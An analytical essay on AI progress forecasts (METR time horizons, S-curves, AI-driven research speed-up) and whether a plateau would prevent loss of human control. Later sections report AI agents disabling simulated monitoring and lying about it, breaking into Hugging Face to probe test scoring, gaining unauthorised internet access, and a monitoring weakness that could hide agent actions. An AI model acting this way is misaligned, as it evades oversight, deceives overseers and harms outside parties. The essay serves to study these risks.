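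Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. So even people who think an explosion is likely mostly expect it to stop well short of a ten-billion-fold gain.

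The other disagreement is about speed, and *r* matters less to it than the popular argument suggests. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade of progress. An *r* below 1 would rule out runaway growth, but people would still have little time to adjust if the first few doublings took a month each.

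## Is AI progress speeding up or levelling off?

The best-known measure of AI ability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and it now doubles about every four. In November 2026, outside investigators found that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In February of that year, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had fitted an S-curve to the best-known measure and put the inflection point in the past. Later models have scored far above that curve, so there is little sign of levelling off yet. It is harder to tell whether progress is steady or still accelerating, partly because the answer depends on the scale used.

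### How long a task can an AI system complete?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main figure, the 50% time horizon. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR times them.
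2. An AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits the curve log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t* to the results. Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is the system's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which *p* is 50%, which works out as 2^(α/β).

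A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do, and do so several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some tasks that take people two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

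In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models from before 2023, both columns use results from the original tasks.)

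Growth is faster when it is measured from a later starting point. This could mean that progress has been accelerating all along, or that it moved to a faster but steady pace around 2024.

The figures are less exact than they look. Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling every 89 days, a 20% drop is only about a month of progress.

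By May, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that figures above that level were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update, used much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article that relies on a report in The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from Opus 4.5's five hours to about 40 is nearly three doublings in less than a year.

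### An S-curve that later models broke

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, and its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

Much of this advantage comes from measuring errors in minutes. A five-minute error is small for GPT-5 but about as large as GPT-4's whole horizon. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts equally for both models. Ge and colleagues admit the comparison is unfair. They present their curve as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

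The curve can still be checked against later models. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. This puts the curve at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, and its ceiling, which is twice that level, at roughly 200. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks that December, before the paper came out, although its confidence interval included 200. Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours is nearly five times the ceiling, and a horizon of a 40-hour week would be twelve times the ceiling.

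Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which would explain a slowdown. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers began training models to do this in 2024. In the combined model, basic ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

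This model's forecast was too low even before the two forecasts were due to diverge. Starting from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes in March 2023, doubling every 196 days gives about six and a half hours in July 2026. Mythos Preview was already well above that in May.

The general idea is still reasonable and resembles Kurzweil's successive S-curves. But in the simplified version that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component slows as it approaches its ceiling. The measured rate has risen instead. Their fitted version allows a temporary rise when reasoning is introduced, which can explain faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but under that version growth should have slowed by now.

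There is also some evidence that basic ability has not stalled. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured by the time people need for it, the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. In a forecast based on data up to April 2026, this horizon passed 7 minutes by 2028 and reached 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves almost all of the tasks, and training in written reasoning may also improve answers given without it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a curve that passed its inflection point in 2024.

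METR rejects S-curve fits because its data show no slowdown, and a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, as Modis's forecasts showed. The ceiling could still be close.

### The same progress on different scales

Steady progress can look exponential on one scale and like an S-curve on another. If a system's ability (α in METR's formula) rises by the same amount every month, its time horizon grows exponentially, but its score on any fixed set of tasks must eventually level off because it can't exceed 100%.

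In the table below, the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, which roughly matches Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%.

| Month | 50% horizon | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 6% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 80% |
| 32 | 256 hours | 94% |
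| 40 | 1,024 hours | 98% |

The scores alone would show an inflection point in month 16 and a plateau two years later, although the system kept improving at the same rate. A benchmark that levels off near 100% therefore isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving.

The set-up of a test can affect the score as much as the model does, so the same test can suggest that a model has a lot of room to improve or almost none. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a test made up of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, but 98.6% at the same setting when different software managed its work. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

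The Epoch Capabilities Index has an open-ended scale, so its scores don't level off at 100%. By Epoch AI's figures, the highest score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with little change in pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that every five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double every four months. The steady rise in the index and the exponential growth in the horizon therefore describe the same progress, and neither implies that it is speeding up.

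A longer horizon does not always mean a proportional gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

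This may explain part of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so leading models crossed the easy stretch during that time. But it cannot explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled the results, their chart almost exactly matched METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where it is a poor guide to task length. They warn that longer tasks may not follow the same pattern, since another flat or steep stretch could begin at any length.

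Some definitions can even make the horizon practically infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses one such definition, the task length at which AI and human success rates cross. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. The same assumption moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. As Ord warned, the enormous horizon comes from the choice of measure.

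### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence for Good's feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the scores of three unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

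Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI, Anthropic would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said that its models had not reached that point. METR's estimate for October is very close to that threshold.

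There are several reasons for caution. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

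Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. That would explain why Anthropic's own index has sped up while the highest score on Epoch AI's index has kept to its usual pace. Unreleased models may be another reason, because Epoch AI cannot test them. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not grow faster, which would rule out one of those inputs but not all of them.

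thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a related point about the evidence. Anyone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. With the internal models included, he thinks that explanation no longer works.

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating, so a single doubling of pace, even if real, is not yet one. If Anthropic now improves twice as fast and stays at that rate, its index will rise in a steeper but still straight line. Published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks, but the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the figures do not show that the pace itself was rising.

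In September, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. METR's result is somewhat more worrying, but METR did not directly test whether each improvement in AI leads to an even larger one. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

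### Weaker results on real research

AI systems do much worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than their results on METR's tasks suggest. From figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often their systems succeed at tasks of different lengths, Naam calculates an 80% horizon (the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time) of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

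An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which could reduce this gap to a factor of three or four. If both horizons grew equally fast, even a 33-fold gap would be only about 20 months of progress.

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap between benchmark and real-world performance is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If this continues, fast progress on benchmarks will not lead to equally fast automation of research. But four months is a short time, and employees may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Both companies also collected the data themselves.

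METR's November update partly supports him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding or mathematics problems because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to train one this way to choose a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

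The most plausible reason to expect a slowdown in the next few years is that AI could become extremely good at everything a program can check, while people still have to decide what is worth trying. Each round of self-improvement would then take at least as long as those decisions.

### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, which has since revised its dates. The table compares it with other forecasts, including one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that thezvi cites.

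| Forecast | What it refers to | Prediction | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software tasks | Many month-long tasks within five years of 2025 | About a week, and on course for a month in 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | Software tasks on a scale like METR's | Tasks of several months by now, more than a year by the end of 2027 | About a week |
| Ge and colleagues | METR's 50% horizon | Levels off after mid-2026 | Well above the forecast |
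| Earlier forecast for answers without written reasoning | 50% horizon on a separate set of tasks | 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| Greenblatt | How much AI speeds up AI progress | 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic, from METR's central estimates |

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about research than about task length. thezvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, and says that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do research by March 2028, but this is not an independent forecast.

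Genewein and colleagues are less certain. They think current trends could continue until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective computing power by about 1,000. But they think today's methods may be equally likely to reach their limits by then.

A shortage of computing power would probably slow progress before it stopped it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in METR's horizon as the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms. It estimates that better algorithms make the same amount of computing power about 3.5 times as effective each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. On these figures, algorithms account for slightly less than half of the progress. If training runs stopped getting larger but algorithms kept improving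 at the same rate, the horizon's doubling time would rise from four months to a little over eight. Algorithms might improve more slowly, though, since researchers need computing power to test new ones.

### What to look for between 2027 and 2029

The next table shows how three possible futures would look on METR's scale, starting from a 40-hour horizon at the end of 2026.

- **Near ceiling:** the horizon follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 80 hours, and it is now at the inflection point.
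- **Steady exponential:** the horizon doubles every four months.
- **Intelligence explosion:** the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

The table counts 2,000 working hours in a year and five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling.

| | Near ceiling | Steady exponential | Intelligence explosion |
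|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, end of 2027 | 71 hours | 320 hours (two months) | 690 hours (four months) |
| Horizon, end of 2028 | 79 hours | 2,560 hours (15 months) | 1.5 million hours (750 years) |
| Horizon, end of 2029 | 80 hours | 20,480 hours (ten years) | 6 billion hours (3 million years) |
| Rise in the index, 2027 | 4 points | 15 points | 21 points |
| Rise in the index, 2028 | less than 1 point | 15 points | 55 points |
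| Speed-up from AI research | Fades | Stays about the same | Grows every year |

A ceiling this close would be fairly obvious by the end of 2027. Steady exponential growth would be much harder to distinguish from an explosion by then, because the horizons would differ by only about a factor of two, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was wider than that. The difference would become unmistakable during 2028, but METR could no longer measure it by timing people, because the tasks required would take a person 750 years.

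## Would levelling off prevent machines from taking control?

By the end of 2028, a plateau and an intelligence explosion would look completely different on METR's scale, but the difference would not show whether people were in control. The runaway argument rests on the assumption that explosive growth ends human control, and the plateau argument rests on the assumption that people keep control if growth levels off. But writers have described all four combinations of fast or slow growth with control kept or lost.

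### Four possible futures

The worst combination is explosive growth followed by extinction. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of this outcome in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot reliably choose what AI systems will end up pursuing, because they train the systems rather than designing them part by part. A machine far more intelligent than people could pursue aims of its own and use up what people need to live, without any hostility towards them. Explosive growth is the quickest route to such a machine, but the argument also applies to one that develops slowly, because it depends on how intelligent the machine is.

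Kurzweil expects very fast growth to end well, with people merging with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that this century will bring the equivalent of 20,000 years of progress, and his promise that people will be funnier and better at music. Whether this counts as keeping control is debatable, since Kurzweil has described 2045 as the point at which people no longer control AI.

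People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI improves step by step and people hand over one role after another, until they have no real influence left.

Modis expects a plateau with people still in charge. He thinks superhuman machines would pose no threat by the middle of this century, and says he would not hesitate to extend that reassurance to 2700.

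| | People lose control | People keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosive growth** | A superintelligent machine wipes out humanity (Yudkowsky and Soares) | People merge with machines and share their intelligence (Kurzweil) |
| **No explosion** | People hand over their roles until they have no influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | Growth levels off and society keeps technology in check (Modis) |

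The popular debate sets extinction against the plateau and mostly ignores the other two.

### What machines would need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, gives three conditions for AI systems to bring about a loss of control themselves:

1. The systems have the necessary abilities. These include carrying out long plans alone, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying themselves to other computers.
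2. They tend to use these abilities harmfully. Somebody may direct them to, or they may be misaligned, which means that their behaviour conflicts with what developers, users or society intend.
3. They have access to something important. The danger depends on what they are connected to (a power grid, for example), which channels they can act through and what they have permission to do.

Oversight also has to fail, or people would notice the problem and correct it in time.

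Growth in AI ability directly brings about only the first condition. It can help bring about the others, because a more capable system is better at hiding what it does and more useful to put in charge of things. But people decide how to train AI systems, where to use them and how closely to watch them, and they will keep making those decisions whether or not growth levels off.

Misalignment can be mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not improve the answers. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated monitoring and then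 made false statements about what they had done.

In February 2026, the experts concluded that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. One reason was that AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not work alone for long enough. That reason is already out of date, because the leading models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week.

Experts still disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

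These conditions cover only systems that actively undermine control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI could disrupt things enough for people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried less about superior machines than about people trusting ordinary ones with jobs they were never designed to do. A plateau would offer little protection against any of these, because none clearly requires machines more intelligent than people.

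### How low would the ceiling have to be?

A plateau prevents a takeover only if it comes below the level of ability that a takeover requires. Nobody knows that level. Suppose, for illustration, that it corresponds to a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon at the end of 2026, and every S-curve begins with a doubling time of about four months.

| How the horizon grows | When it reaches 2,000 hours |
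|---|---|
| Explosion: the first doubling takes four months and each later one 20% less time than the last | March 2028 |
| Doubling every four months | November 2028 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | March 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 2,500 hours | August 2029 |
| Doubling every eight months | October 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | never |

A ceiling at twice the dangerous level delays takeover by only four months compared with endless exponential growth, and a ceiling just 25% above the dangerous level delays it by only nine. A ceiling of 1,000 hours prevents takeover, although AI systems would still become 25 times as capable on this scale as they are now.

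Slower growth helps more than a high ceiling does. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, people would have nearly two more years to learn how to detect misalignment, test ways of monitoring AI systems and decide what each system should have access to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on controlling misaligned systems as still in its early stages, so the extra time could help substantially. That benefit would be lost if companies and governments spent the time connecting AI systems to everything they could.

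The level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous can also change. Better oversight raises it, because a system then needs more ability to get around its overseers. Giving a system wider access lowers it, and Skynet, with its control of nuclear missiles, is the extreme case. The risk could therefore still rise if AI stopped improving but people kept giving it more authority.

### Losing control without a takeover

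The most detailed account of how this might happen is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people pressure them by voting, striking and boycotting companies. A less obvious reason is that they cannot function without people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

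AI could remove this dependence. If machines did most of the work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that did not. Countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Wages would fall, and governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

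People might hardly notice at first that their share of economic power was shrinking, because they could be richer than ever through investments or government payments. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would later outbid them for land and energy, even without any plan to harm them, until many people could not afford necessities in a booming economy.

People would presumably try to stop machines from taking control, but each remedy has a drawback. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, this keeps people out of poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

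Levelling off would prevent machines from taking control if AI stopped improving at a low enough level. The takeover scenario requires machines that can compete with people in almost every role, and if AI levelled off well short of that, employers and governments would still need people. Levelling off above that point would not help much, because companies take years to adopt a new technology and could go on replacing people long after AI had stopped improving.

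### Would superhuman intelligence be enough?

Modis gives several reasons why machines would not take over even if they became extremely powerful. First, he doubts that anyone will want the 10⁵⁰ FLOP/s that Kurzweil gives as the ultimate figure. He expects the real total to fall short of it by a factor of at least 10²⁵, because people will stop wanting more, as they did with faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. But this still allows up to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 140 times the world's present AI computing power. If one brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith thought likely, that is enough for ten billion brains.

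His second reason is that machines lack bodies and the knowledge needed to make them. Human bodies grow, heal and fight disease in ways that scientists do not fully understand. If people supplied the missing knowledge, Modis argues, they would surely build in safeguards or withhold the power to take over. If the machines had to discover it themselves, they would need bodies to do the research, but they could not build those bodies without that knowledge.

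The puzzle disappears if machines do not need bodies like ours. A factory can repair a robot that cannot heal. A machine could also act through people, by persuading them, paying them or giving them orders. Human dictators rarely fight in person, and they do not need to know how wounds heal. Modis's point about safeguards is better, but it assumes that developers know how to build reliable ones, which they failed to do even for the agent that was supposed to collect a coin.

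Modis also observes that the most intelligent people are generally not the richest, the most powerful or the most famous. This is true, but people differ from one another in intelligence far less than they differ from chimpanzees, and humans have power over chimpanzees. Machines would also have advantages besides intelligence, since developers can copy a trained system thousands of times and the copies can work together without sleep. Such a group might gain power even if each copy were no more intelligent than an able person.

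Still, Modis is right that intelligence alone does not bring power. A highly intelligent machine with no connection to the outside world and no one willing to carry out its suggestions could do very little. This is a good reason to limit what AI systems can access, but not to assume they are harmless, because companies build AI agents to act in the outside world.

### Can society stop a runaway trend?

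Modis thinks society regulates itself better than its members realise. One of his examples is nuclear power, whose share of the world's energy grew much faster in the 1970s than the shares of coal, oil and gas had in their early years. He suspects this haste caused several major accidents. Environmentalists protested, and growth slowed to a more natural rate. He compares the protesters to puppets moved by deeper forces, and thinks society would have found some other way to slow nuclear power's growth if they had not protested.

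This example shows people restraining a powerful technology, but they did so after the accidents. Road deaths are even less reassuring. Modis's supposed natural limit meant about 36,000 deaths a year in a country of 150 million, roughly the American population in 1950. Society can learn from harm like this because it survives each crash and can change the rules afterwards, which it could not do after permanently losing control to machines.

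In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives a more modern version of Modis's argument. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better. In them, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually reacted to upheaval. He expects AI to provoke political movements and major conflicts. The reaction might even come before the machines do, because people respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

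This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people do nothing, but it does not show that people would win. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend more on military science. Kulveit and colleagues would also reply that strikes, taxes and elections work because companies and governments need people, and that AI could weaken all three.

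Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Slower growth would give opponents more time to organise before that changed, but they may see little reason to act while AI is still making most people richer.

### Who would keep the power on?

Machines also depend on people to run the power stations, repair the transmission lines and operate the factories that make the most advanced chips. A machine that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt a Skynet-style takeover in the near future, and it would remain strong as long as robots could not do these jobs. A plateau in robotics would therefore be valuable even if AI software kept improving.

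A machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to obey them. It might pay them, deceive them or threaten them, or wait until robots could replace them. In gradual disempowerment, people might keep the power on for decades without much say in how the machines use it.

People and machines depend on each other. In his essay on the singularity, Dennett warned that people had become so reliant on the Internet that a crash could destroy society within days. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers came to rely on AI as heavily, people might be unable to switch it off without causing similar harm.

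### What AI agents did in 2026

Until this year, most of the evidence about AI systems escaping their limits came from laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports another incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

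These incidents show that AI agents can harm outsiders long before superintelligence exists. The agents were capable enough and found a way to get access, and the safeguards did not stop them in time. Further harm is therefore likely even if AI capabilities stay at today's level.

These incidents do not show an attempt to gain power. METR investigated the July attack and thought its main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. There was also no lasting loss of control, since OpenAI contained the September incident and changed its systems afterwards.

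The evidence that nothing worse happened depends on monitoring that had gaps. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not checked this.

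OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. The company says it found no escape route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Because the agents were following instructions, the exercise is evidence of their abilities but doesn't show whether they would try to escape without being told to.

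### How far did the companies restrain themselves?

The pauses that followed are a small test of Modis's claim that society slows down runaway trends. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

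OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, its second pause in three months, and started again after 11 days. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, with pretraining of the company's next model postponed from November until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as safety and monitoring. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress on security by January.

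This is better evidence of restraint than a pause forced by an accident. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, and its new investors might have preferred it to hurry. However, smaller research projects have continued, and Anthropic alone decides when to resume.

The pauses are also short compared with the pace of progress. If time horizons double every four months, a complete six-week stop makes them about 21% shorter on any later date than they would have been without it, and an 11-day stop makes them about 6% shorter. The time is useful if developers spend it fixing known flaws, but it is much too short for society to work out how to live with far more capable machines.

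Competition makes longer pauses difficult. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, points out that other forces are still pushing for faster development. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying among the leaders to set a good example, because it also encourages others to race. Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. He wants a federal law that requires companies to assess the risks before each new training run and lets a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. An American law would not bind developers in other countries, but it would stop American companies from gaining an advantage over one another by ignoring it.

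A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. People, rather than energy or physics, would set this plateau. But such a limit would still allow machines more intelligent than people, so it would prevent a takeover only if a takeover required more intelligence than the limit allowed, or if the other safeguards held.
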